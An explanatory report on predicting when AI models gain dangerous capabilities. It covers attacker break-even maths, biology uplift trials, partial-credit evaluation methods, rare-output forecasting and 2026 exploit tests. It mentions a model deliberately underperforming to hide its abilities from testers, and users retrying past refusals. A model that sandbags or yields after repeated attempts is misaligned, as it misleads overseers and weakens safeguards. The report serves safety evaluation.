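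Heavy sampling, like retrying in ordinary use, works only when each attempt takes few resources and the results can be checked reliably. Programming puzzles meet both conditions, but laboratory procedures and day-long agent runs do not. The method also fails on multiple-choice tests, where random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. If it spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong options, it answers correctly. If it puts the whole 60% on one of them, it answers wrongly. A forecaster must therefore predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as the probability of the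 correct one.

The researchers measured how closely performance on each question followed training compute in five families of models. On a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log of the probability of the correct answer. The share fell to 40% when they compared that probability with those of the wrong options. Switching to the Brier score hardly helped, even though it is continuous and had made jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, which shows that a smooth score can still be hard to predict.

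To study the ability in weaker models, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models that still scored no better than chance, training them further on examples of the task. The ability then appeared at a lower level of general capability, and more examples lowered that level further. By measuring this shift for different amounts of data, they could extrapolate to a model given almost no examples and estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

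The method was tested on abilities that larger models already had, so its predictions were made in hindsight, though without using the larger models' results. It worked up to 4.3 times ahead in training compute on a broad knowledge test and 3.9 times on school maths problems, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times on two other language tests. All of these are well short of the 13-fold gap between the GPT-3 models that learned three-digit and five-digit sums. For dangerous abilities, testers would also need good examples of the harmful task to train on.

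An ability that arrives abruptly can still be forecast. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starting points. Each suddenly learned to copy sequences from earlier in the text. An attention head that focuses on the previous word formed first, typically 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the run. Howe settled on a forecasting rule before testing it on new runs. The ability arrived within the predicted 300-step window in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a different language. Watching the training loss gave only about 50 steps' notice.

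The warning sign depended on knowing what the head was for. Howe also built a language in which focusing on the previous word was useful for something else, and trained ten models that could not learn to copy. The simple rule raised a false alarm in all ten. Adding a second signal, the first small improvements in copying, removed the false alarms. Nobody has identified the components behind most dangerous abilities in comparable detail, and for frontier models the approach is still more a promising idea than a usable method.

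Most of this work also concerns pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can change performance substantially without any change in pre-training compute. A curve fitted to pre-training compute could therefore miss a gain from later training. Forecasts for individual tasks have also been much noisier than forecasts of loss.

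### Three cases to keep apart

An ability can improve smoothly while a strict score for it stays near zero. The translated eBay search that put "used" at the end would fail an exact-match test, although it returned the same items as the reference translation. Users benefit before the score rises, so a score near zero underestimates what the system can already do. Measuring what users gain from the system avoids this problem.

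Some abilities improve smoothly but are useful only when the whole answer is right, as with the phone number. The strict score is the right one for these abilities. A finer score can still give early warning if the tester can work out what it implies for complete successes. For example, a seemingly modest rise in correct digits, from 67% to 82%, takes ten-digit answers from almost never fully right to fully right one time in seven.

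If the jump in ability is real, finer scoring may show nothing until the ability arrives, so a tester has to rely on signs inside the model, on fine-tuning, or on a wide safety margin. Real jumps are exceptions to step 2, since reliability does not improve steadily, but they strengthen step 4 because a failure today would be even weaker evidence about the next model.

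## How reliable a system must be to help someone cause harm

According to step 3 of the argument, people who want to cause harm, like any other users, have alternatives and ignore a system until it works better than those alternatives. An attacker's choice resembles the typist's, but the consequences of a failed attempt can range from losing a fraction of a cent to going to prison, so usability thresholds vary far more between crimes than between typists.

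### The attacker's break-even point

Suppose an attempt with the system succeeds with probability q, and a success is worth G to the attacker. Each attempt costs c, which includes money, time, the effort of checking the output and the risk of punishment. Spending the same time on the best alternative would leave the attacker V better off. The system is worth using when q·G − c is greater than V, so the break-even success rate is

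q* = (c + V)/G.

If a fraudulent message costs one cent to send, a successful one brings in $500, and the sender has no other way to make money, then q* is 0.002%, or one success in 50,000 messages.

Skill has opposing effects on the threshold. Experts have a high V because they can manage without the system, but they also spot its mistakes faster, which lowers c. A novice who could not attempt the crime alone has a V of zero but may be unable to check the system's output.

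The risk of detection matters most to someone who keeps trying. If the police catch the attacker after a failed attempt with probability d, and the attacker otherwise tries again, the chance of succeeding before getting caught is

q/(q + (1 − q)·d).

This equals one half when q = d/(1 + d). For even odds, the chance that an attempt succeeds must be about the same as the chance that a failure leads to arrest. If the police trace one failure in 10,000, a success rate of 0.01% is enough. If they trace one in five, the attacker needs about 17%. Better detection therefore raises the reliability that an AI system must reach before it is much use to a criminal.

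### What a 1% success rate is worth

Mass fraud, attacks on software and biological weapons allow very different numbers of attempts. The numbers of attempts below are invented, and the calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success.

| Type of attack | Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 1% per attempt | Success rate needed for an even chance |
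|---|---|---|---|
| Mass fraud | 100,000 | virtually certain (about 1,000 successes expected) | 0.0007% |
| Software attack | 300 | 95% | 0.23% |
| Biological weapon | 3 | 3% | 21% |

A fraudster loses almost nothing when a message fails, because most recipients ignore it. A payment shows that a message worked, so the fraudster doesn't have to check separately. A system can therefore be useful for fraud if it writes messages more cheaply than a person does, even if the messages are no better.

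Someone attacking software can often test an attempt on their own copy of the program, where a failure alerts nobody and a script can check whether the attempt worked. Attempts against a live target are riskier because a failed one may set off an alarm. How many times an attacker can retry with little risk or effort therefore depends on how much of the attack they can rehearse in private.

Biological work is slow, uses up materials, and often gives unclear results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as a normal part of laboratory work. Someone who can't tell why an attempt failed may repeat the same mistake, so the few available retries help less than the formula suggests.

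An attacker may consider a 3% chance of success too low to justify trying, but the risk to everyone else would not be negligible. If success would kill a million people, a single campaign with those odds would cause 30,000 deaths in expectation. Some people might also try anyway because they overestimate the system or see no alternative.

Step 3 therefore has to be applied to each crime separately. Fraudsters could find a model useful long before anyone could use it to build a biological weapon, so heavy use in fraud is weak evidence of how much biological risk the model poses.

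### Novices, experts and systems that act alone

A novice usually wants to reproduce something that experts already know how to do. To help, the system has to supply the missing knowledge in a form the novice can follow, and its mistakes have to be rare or obvious enough that someone without training can still succeed.

An expert starts much closer to success than a novice. If a system doubles everyone's chances, a novice might go from 1% to 2% and an expert from 30% to 60%. Experts can also use a system when half of its suggestions are wrong, because they can discard the wrong ones. But an expert who wants to go beyond known results needs ideas that are not in any manual, and a system may be excellent at teaching known methods without producing such ideas.

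The only large trial of software attacks among the studies considered here found hints that novices gain more from AI than people with technical backgrounds do. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested 157 people on hacking challenges, giving half the people access to AI models from 2025. On the easiest sequence of challenges, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among those with technical backgrounds. Most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder sequences with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that the models helped people more with getting started than with finishing.

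A system that acts without people has to pass the stricter threshold for unchecked use. Someone using such a system also wouldn't need to recruit anyone, so a system that passed this threshold could be dangerous even if its user had no skill.

In biology, AI agents still make poor decisions on their own. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 points in real research projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, though these follow what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative. Agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An agent that is too unreliable to work alone could therefore be very useful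 to an expert who knows what to point out.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on novices comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet without AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial used versions without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

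Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. Three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA (cloning), and producing a harmless virus. Participants also had a warm-up task in measuring liquids and a final task in measuring RNA. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

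The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so, and five without it.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Cloning | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
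| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

No difference in the table is statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest, and it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% with AI against 63% without). The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and more people in the AI group than in the other group completed each step except the final step of cloning. After the trial, they combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

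People compared AI with the internet, which was already a strong source of help. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what careful manual technique looks like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Would-be attackers who have never tried a model may overrate it in the same way.

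### What the null result rules out

The trial does rule out an effect as large as many experts expected. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed before the results predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, a gap of 15 points. The upper end of the trial's interval for that gap was 6.9 points.

The trial is much less informative about smaller effects. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. A trial like this would have missed the effect nearly two times in three if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, and about one time in four if AI had tripled them.

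The results for individual tasks suggest that cloning held some participants back. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try producing a virus. In the AI group, 14 people produced a virus, and ten of them were missing only cloning. In the internet group, nine people produced one, and four of them were missing only cloning. If everyone had managed the cloning, 18% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would have finished, so removing this one bottleneck could have turned a slight disadvantage for AI into an advantage. With numbers this small, the gap could still be due to chance, but a later model would not have to improve at every task to change the main result.

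In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, examined why cloning had gone so badly. The original analysis found that 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials but only 12 had completed the task, which suggested that poor manual technique was the main problem. The participants' notebooks showed that many had also asked for wrong materials and then used those instead. Only 29 had made choices in their last attempt that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), about double the 21% (12 of 56) that the original figures imply.

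The 29 were probably better than average with their hands too, so 41% may be too high for the group as a whole. But choosing materials was a problem that participants could solve at a computer, and the models had often given them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

If a model improves people's performance on single steps but shows no effect on completion of the full sequence, a better model could therefore have very different effects. It could raise completion quickly if wrong advice was the main obstacle. If the obstacle was physical skill, better advice would get people a little further through the tasks, but most would still not finish.

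Participants may also have used the models badly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), suggests that trials can understate what people will eventually achieve, because users need time to learn and others may build better tools around a model. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to be enough.

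Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Its results, published in February 2026, described models that were already old.

### Scoring like a virologist

The trial's result was surprising because the same generation of models did so well on written tests. The best known of these is the Virology Capabilities Test, for which virologists wrote and reviewed 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Each question offers several statements, and the person or model must pick all the correct ones. The test leaves out openly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of risky knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of experts on questions in their own specialities.

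Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used this test and seven others to measure how much AI helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. Novices got 5.1% of the virology questions right without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts with the internet but no AI got 22.2%. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, took the written tests, though each answered many questions.

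Across all eight tests, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI. The paper's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio; the share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high. Models working alone often did better than novices using AI, so the novices were probably spoiling or ignoring some good answers.

AI provided no uplift on one test, in which participants had to design a virology experiment. Those without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the advantage of having a model that could find and explain such papers. If so, uplift again depended on what resources participants had without AI.

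The results of the written tests and the laboratory trial are therefore compatible. Models from 2025 had passed the threshold for helping a novice answer a virologist's questions, but there is no good evidence that they had passed the threshold for helping a novice do a virologist's work. A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test is a reason to run a laboratory trial, but it cannot replace one.

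Access was also easy in the computer study, where nearly 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. In the hacking trial, by contrast, models refused at least one request from half the people using them, and 40% of those people needed three or more further attempts to get an answer. Refusals make each attempt take more effort, but evidently not always much more.

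### Materials, hands and defences

Many people doubt that a model that passes a technical test would bring an attacker much closer to having a weapon. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill, perhaps accomplices, and enough secrecy to avoid arrest. A model could give perfect advice and still leave most of these problems unsolved.

The laboratory trial offers considerable support for this view. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to join the stages into one continuous project. About 94% of people still failed to complete the core tasks. A lone novice outside the trial would have found it harder. Professional scientists have had a similar experience with AI. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and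 MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but it helps them less in the laboratory.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, argues that practical skill is a weaker barrier than it sounds. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put in writing, and the three scientists object to treating it as one thing. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without a teacher, while diagnosing an undocumented fault takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

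The trial supports them on one point, since more than half the internet group learned to grow cells. The organisers had expected this to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. But the low success rates for cloning and virus production suggest that most beginners can still fail to master a series of skills within eight weeks, even if each skill is learnable on its own.

AI could plausibly remove several of these bottlenecks. Better models already give fewer wrong instructions. A model that can look at a photograph might recognise a common fault with a well-documented remedy, a skill that Jia and colleagues think takes a beginner weeks to months to learn. OpenAI has tested whether a model can improve a standard method for joining pieces of DNA, which it chose partly because success is easy to measure. Progress will probably be slower in most laboratory work, where feedback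 is less clear. Machines that carry out experiments could eventually replace some of the manual skill.

When AI makes the technical part easier, the overall risk rises even if AI can't help with the other barriers. Suppose someone who succeeds in the laboratory has a 5% chance of overcoming them. If AI raises the chance of laboratory success from 6% to 60%, the overall chance of causing harm rises from 0.3% to 3%. The other barriers make the risk twenty times lower in both cases, but it still grows tenfold.

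The objection is strongest where one of those barriers is almost impossible to get past, such as a licence requirement for a material that nobody can obtain without one. Defences can also improve as models do. If suppliers check customers more carefully, or police trace more failed attempts, a model must be more reliable to be useful to an attacker.

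## What partial credit can and cannot show

Laboratory trials with people are slow and expensive, so evaluators mostly test models without human participants, on tasks with several stages. If they count only end-to-end success, they often record zero for one model after another, with no trend to fit, and then a rapid rise.

Partial credit lets evaluators track progress on tasks that agents rarely complete. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test in which agents operate a computer, uses about 27 checkpoints per task, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) makes partial credit the main score when full success is close to zero.

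To assess a dangerous capability, a developer needs to know how likely the model is to complete the whole task, even if the chance is only one in 10,000. A ranking of failures doesn't provide this probability. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate it without waiting for a success.

### Multiplying the stages

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models on tasks that included the skills a model would need to spread and support itself without human help. If a model never completed a task, they turned to milestones. They divided the task into stages that had to happen in a fixed order and started the model at the beginning of each stage, with a correct human-written solution to the earlier stages already in place. They then ran each stage several times and multiplied the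 success rates:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where p₁ is the success rate at the first stage, p₂ the rate at the second once the first is complete, and so on.

Testing each stage of a task separately takes far fewer runs than testing the whole task. Suppose a task has two stages and a model passes each one time in 20, so it completes the task one time in 400. A tester who runs the whole task 100 times has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. If the tester instead runs each stage 100 times, they can expect about five passes at each and can multiply the two rates to estimate how often the model would complete the whole task.

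### Letting an expert choose

When a model could not pass a stage even from a prepared start, Phuong and colleagues used a method called "expert best-of-N". At each step, the model proposes N possible actions, and the testers sort them from most to least probable, using the probabilities the model assigns. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress, and the model carries it out.

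The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the model has received. If the expert picks option number i, the method counts this as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which corresponds to a probability of

1/(i(i + 1)).

The first option therefore counts as 1/2, the second as 1/6 and the third as 1/12. If the expert picks the first option twice and then the third, the estimated chance that the model would have taken this path on its own is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or about 2%.

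### Ten tasks with known answers

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on tasks that models could sometimes complete, to compare the estimates with real success rates. The ten tasks had two to eight milestones each and included fixing a program, analysing a table of food sales, and following puzzles from folder to folder. GPT-4o attempted six and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted four. The researchers ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times. For the expert method, they ran each task three times, with 16 proposed actions at each step.

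| Task | Measured success | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 95% | 77% | 5.5% |
| Volume of a gas | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Puzzles in folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Number sequence | 76% | 67% | 14% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 32% | 1.7% |
| Fixing a program | 40% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 29% | 25% | 1.7% |
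| Marathon pace | 25% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| Changing a script twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The milestone estimate was too low for all ten tasks, by 14 percentage points on average. For seven of them, the measured rate was outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval. Underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates, because they make a model look less capable than it is.

The multiplication itself works well. When Højmark and colleagues counted a run as successful only if it also submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order, nine of the ten measured rates fell within the interval. But models often reach the right result by another route. On the gas problem, 58% of runs passed every milestone in order, but 91% got the right final answer. The researchers deliberately chose tasks whose stages depend on each other, which favours the method. Someone working on a large program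 can usually fix the faults in several orders, so milestones would probably miss even more successes there.

The prepared starting points are another source of error. On the script task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their poor solutions made the second stage harder for the runs that continued from them. When the researchers used a human-written solution to the first stage instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. The model completed the task with every milestone in order 1% of the time, so the first estimate was too low and the second was too high.

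The expert method did much worse, and its estimates had little relation to the measured rates. The main fault is that the method counts even the model's first choice as only 1/2. If a model doubles a number correctly eight times in a row and the expert accepts its first option each time, the estimate is 1/2⁸, or 0.4%. The method gave that estimate for a task the model completed 96% of the time.

No table could convert the bits of expert help a model needs on a task into the rate at which it would succeed alone. Højmark and colleagues point out that a tester could lengthen an easy task with trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", until it needed as many bits of help as a very hard one. The two tasks would then have the same score but very different success rates. Bits of expert help may still show that a model needs less assistance than its predecessor on the same task.

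Ten small tasks and two old models provide limited evidence about how large the errors are. The real success rates were also mostly between 25% and 96%, but evaluators need these methods most when success is rare. However, the reasons for the errors don't depend on the models, and alternative routes are probably more common in longer tasks.

### What newer work has changed

One improvement is to stop requiring agents to reach checkpoints in a fixed order. *OSWorld 2.0* checks the state of the computer at the end of a run against every checkpoint, so an agent gets credit however it reached that state. This makes the partial score fairer, but the score still isn't a probability of completing the task.

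*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what testers can conclude when a model fails every run at every milestone. Its example is a four-milestone task from Phuong and colleagues' paper, in which both Gemini models failed all ten runs at each milestone. Phuong and colleagues had put the chance of completing the whole task in a single attempt below one in 2,700. But someone who misuses a model can try many times, and the risk then depends heavily on what a failed attempt destroys.

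If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass all four milestones in a row. The forty failures then show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same failures support that claim for only ten attempts.

If the true success rate at each milestone were 8.8%, forty failures in a row would still happen one time in 40, so the test can't confidently rule that rate out. At that rate, an agent that starts again after every failure has about a 0.5% chance of finishing within 100 attempts, while one that keeps its progress has a 98% chance. Many real attackers can save their progress, for example by keeping a stolen password while they work on the next step.

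Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that even these limits depend on assumptions the test does not check. They hold only if the agent has no other route to the goal, its attempts do not share a hidden cause of success, and it does no better in real use than from the testers' prepared starting points.

Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate rare events, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted one in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They start many responses at once and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they copy the partial responses that seem to be heading towards the rare event, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that the total stays the same. If they split a response with a weight of 1% into ten copies, each copy has a weight of 0.1%. If three of those copies end in the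 rare event, the three together add 0.3% to the estimate.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average, whichever responses they choose to copy. Neither of the 2024 methods has this guarantee. But they tested it on single written responses, such as toxic stories. To use it on an agent, testers would have to copy the agent's whole working environment partway through a task. They can do that when the agent is working on a simulated computer network, but not when the work involves cells in a dish.

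### Two systems that average 80%

An average over stages can hide a bottleneck, even when testers have measured every stage perfectly. Suppose System A passes each of a task's five stages 80% of the time, while System B always passes the first four and never passes the fifth. Both average 80%, but A completes the whole task 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time and B never does.

Scoring each system by how many stages it completes before failing makes the comparison worse. B always completes four of the five stages, or 80%. A completes 2.7 on average, or 54%, because many of its runs end early. B therefore scores higher even though it never finishes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a score of this kind, the average number of steps completed in its 32-step simulated attack, but it also reports complete successes.

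| System | Success at the five stages | Average | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 33% |
| A, after improving evenly | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% | 59% |
| B | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% | 80% | 0% |
| B, after learning the fifth stage half the time | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 50% | 90% | 50% |
| B, after nearly mastering it | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 90% | 98% | 90% |

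B looks safe to anyone who measures only end-to-end success. Its earlier versions could have mastered the first four stages one after another while the score stayed at zero. Because the fifth stage is the only remaining obstacle, any improvement there raises B's success rate on the whole task by the same amount. No single skill would make such a difference for A, since perfecting one stage would raise its success rate from 33% to 41%.

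The lowest stage score is therefore more informative than the average. A system can't complete the whole task more often than it passes its worst stage, so a 0% score on any stage means it currently can't complete the task. An average of 80% over five stages is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 33%. The lowest stage is also where to look for signs of change.

But even if B fails the fifth stage ten times out of ten, its true success rate on that stage, and on the whole task, could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). It makes sense to spend most of the runs on the stage that seems to be blocking the system.

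The danger also depends on who is using the system. A person who can do the fifth stage but none of the others would always succeed with B's help, but only 41% of the time with A's. Cloning was such a stage in the laboratory trial with novices, since an experienced biologist would not have needed help with it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* accordingly scores a model that acts alone on complete success, and a model that helps a human attacker on success at separate subtasks.

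### Easy marks

Partial credit can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a simulated attack has 20 checkpoints. The first 15 are routine work, such as listing the computers on a network, and the last five are hard. A model that can do only the routine work scores 75%. If its two predecessors scored 25% and 50%, a straight line through the three results reaches 100% with the next model, even though none of the three has made any progress on the hard checkpoints.

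Testing each skill separately has a similar weakness, because agents often struggle to string together steps they can do individually. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* therefore tests models on complete cyberattack scenarios.

Designers can limit the problem by giving more weight to the hard stages, as *Beyond pass@1* allows, but someone must then decide how much each stage matters. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, sets the score to zero if the agent fails a mandatory requirement, and reports average scores and complete passes separately. Developers could avoid most of these difficulties by publishing the success rate at each stage, so that readers could see whether the points came from routine stages or hard ones.

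### How hard the testers tried

All these scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix. It solved about 33% of the problems. The best public result known to use the same model was 62.2%, from a team that had built more elaborate software around it.

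Setting aside luck and leaked test questions, a score shows the least a model can do, and better tools may get more out of it later. Those gains compound over the stages of a long task. If better tools raise success at each of five stages from 60% to 80%, success on the whole task rises from 8% to 33%, with no change to the model.

The computing budget, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), matters just as much. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon on short hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the tasks that would show the most advanced abilities.

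A low compute budget also distorts the trend. Newer models gained more from a large budget than older ones did, and over the past year the time horizon grew about 60% faster at the higher budget. A tester who kept the budget fixed at the low level to make the comparison fair would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving. AISI recommends testing at several budgets and treating the result as a lower bound if the score is still rising at the largest one. Extra compute doesn't help on every test, though. On a test of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

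A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case even a generous budget and good tools could leave its real ability hidden.

### Forecasting the next score

The average score on a collection of tasks is also a form of partial credit, and it often rises smoothly enough to extrapolate. Pimpale and colleagues forecast such scores in two steps. First, they used a straight line to predict the rating of the best model available on a given date, with ratings taken from a website where users compare two models' answers. Then they used an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a test score. They tested the method on past results from 38 models, using only earlier models to predict later ones, and its typical error for the leading models was about 10 percentage points.

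Their forecasts for January 2026 show how much scores depend on elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified they predicted 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best available ones. They expected the score to reach 90% around March 2026 with good elicitation, but nearly two years later, in January 2028, with simple tools.

The method assumes that progress continues in the same way. Pimpale and colleagues warn that their forecasts might be too low because the method ignores models trained to reason for longer before answering. It also drew on data from only a few leading models, and some of its trials on past data covered as little as two months.

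A more basic problem is that forecasts are unreliable when scores are close to zero, as they often are for dangerous capabilities. Suppose one model solves 1 task in 100 and the next solves 2. An S-shaped curve through those two results reaches 50% after five or six more models, if each is as big an improvement as the last. If the second model had happened to solve 3 tasks instead, the curve would reach 50% after only three more, so a single lucky success can make the problem look much more urgent. If both models solve no tasks, there is no way to estimate the curve's slope.

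Even an accurate forecast of system B's average would be of little use in predicting when it will pass the fifth stage.

### From a thousand requests to a million

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different kind of extrapolation, from a small test of a model to heavy use of the same model. A model that refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 may still give a harmful answer the other time. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured the probability of a harmful answer for each request in a test and tracked how the highest probability grew as they added more requests.

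Researchers found that if p is the highest probability of a harmful answer among n requests, −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests gets a harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one 0.1% of the time. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Another fall of a quarter gives 0.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests, and two more after that give about 5% for the riskiest of a million. The forecast can therefore predict harmful answers even if the test produced none.

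The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their misuse tests of this kind, the method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest ones.

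The forecast fails if real users ask different kinds of questions from those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their requests after seeing what works, as a determined attacker would. The method also relies on the ten riskiest requests, so a test that contains none of the dangerous kind will produce a reassuring forecast however carefully the testers extrapolate.

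Counting requests also works only for things the model can already do, at least occasionally. More requests will eventually produce a rare answer, but they will not get system B past a stage it cannot pass. Counting requests to the present model cannot show when a later model will pass that stage, because that prediction requires evidence of how the ability is changing.

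## Cyber attack tests in 2026 as a trial of the argument

Cyber attacks offer the best test so far of the four-step argument. A computer can usually check whether an attack worked, so testers can run hundreds of attempts and count the complete successes. AI companies also released a series of much stronger models in 2026, and several groups ran the same tests on successive models. The results bear mainly on step 2, that reliability improves steadily, and step 4, that near-zero success today is weak evidence about the next model.

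### From two exploits to 181

An attacker usually starts by finding a vulnerability (a flaw that could let someone misuse a program) and then writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). In early 2026 the best AI models were good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at writing exploits.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. The researchers then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had found. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total.

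A month later Anthropic repeated the experiment with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and reached an important intermediate stage in another 29 attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives no exact number of attempts for either model. If each had made 400, the success rates would be 0.5% for the earlier model and 45% for Mythos Preview.

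Both models attacked a test copy of one part of Firefox. The copy lacked the browser's layers of defence, including the sandbox, which limits what a compromised part of the browser can reach. An attacker would have needed more than one of these exploits to take over a real user's computer.

Opus 4.6's two successes cost about $2,000 each, which many attackers could afford. The exploits were too crude to work on a real browser, which would have been a bigger problem for an attacker than the cost.

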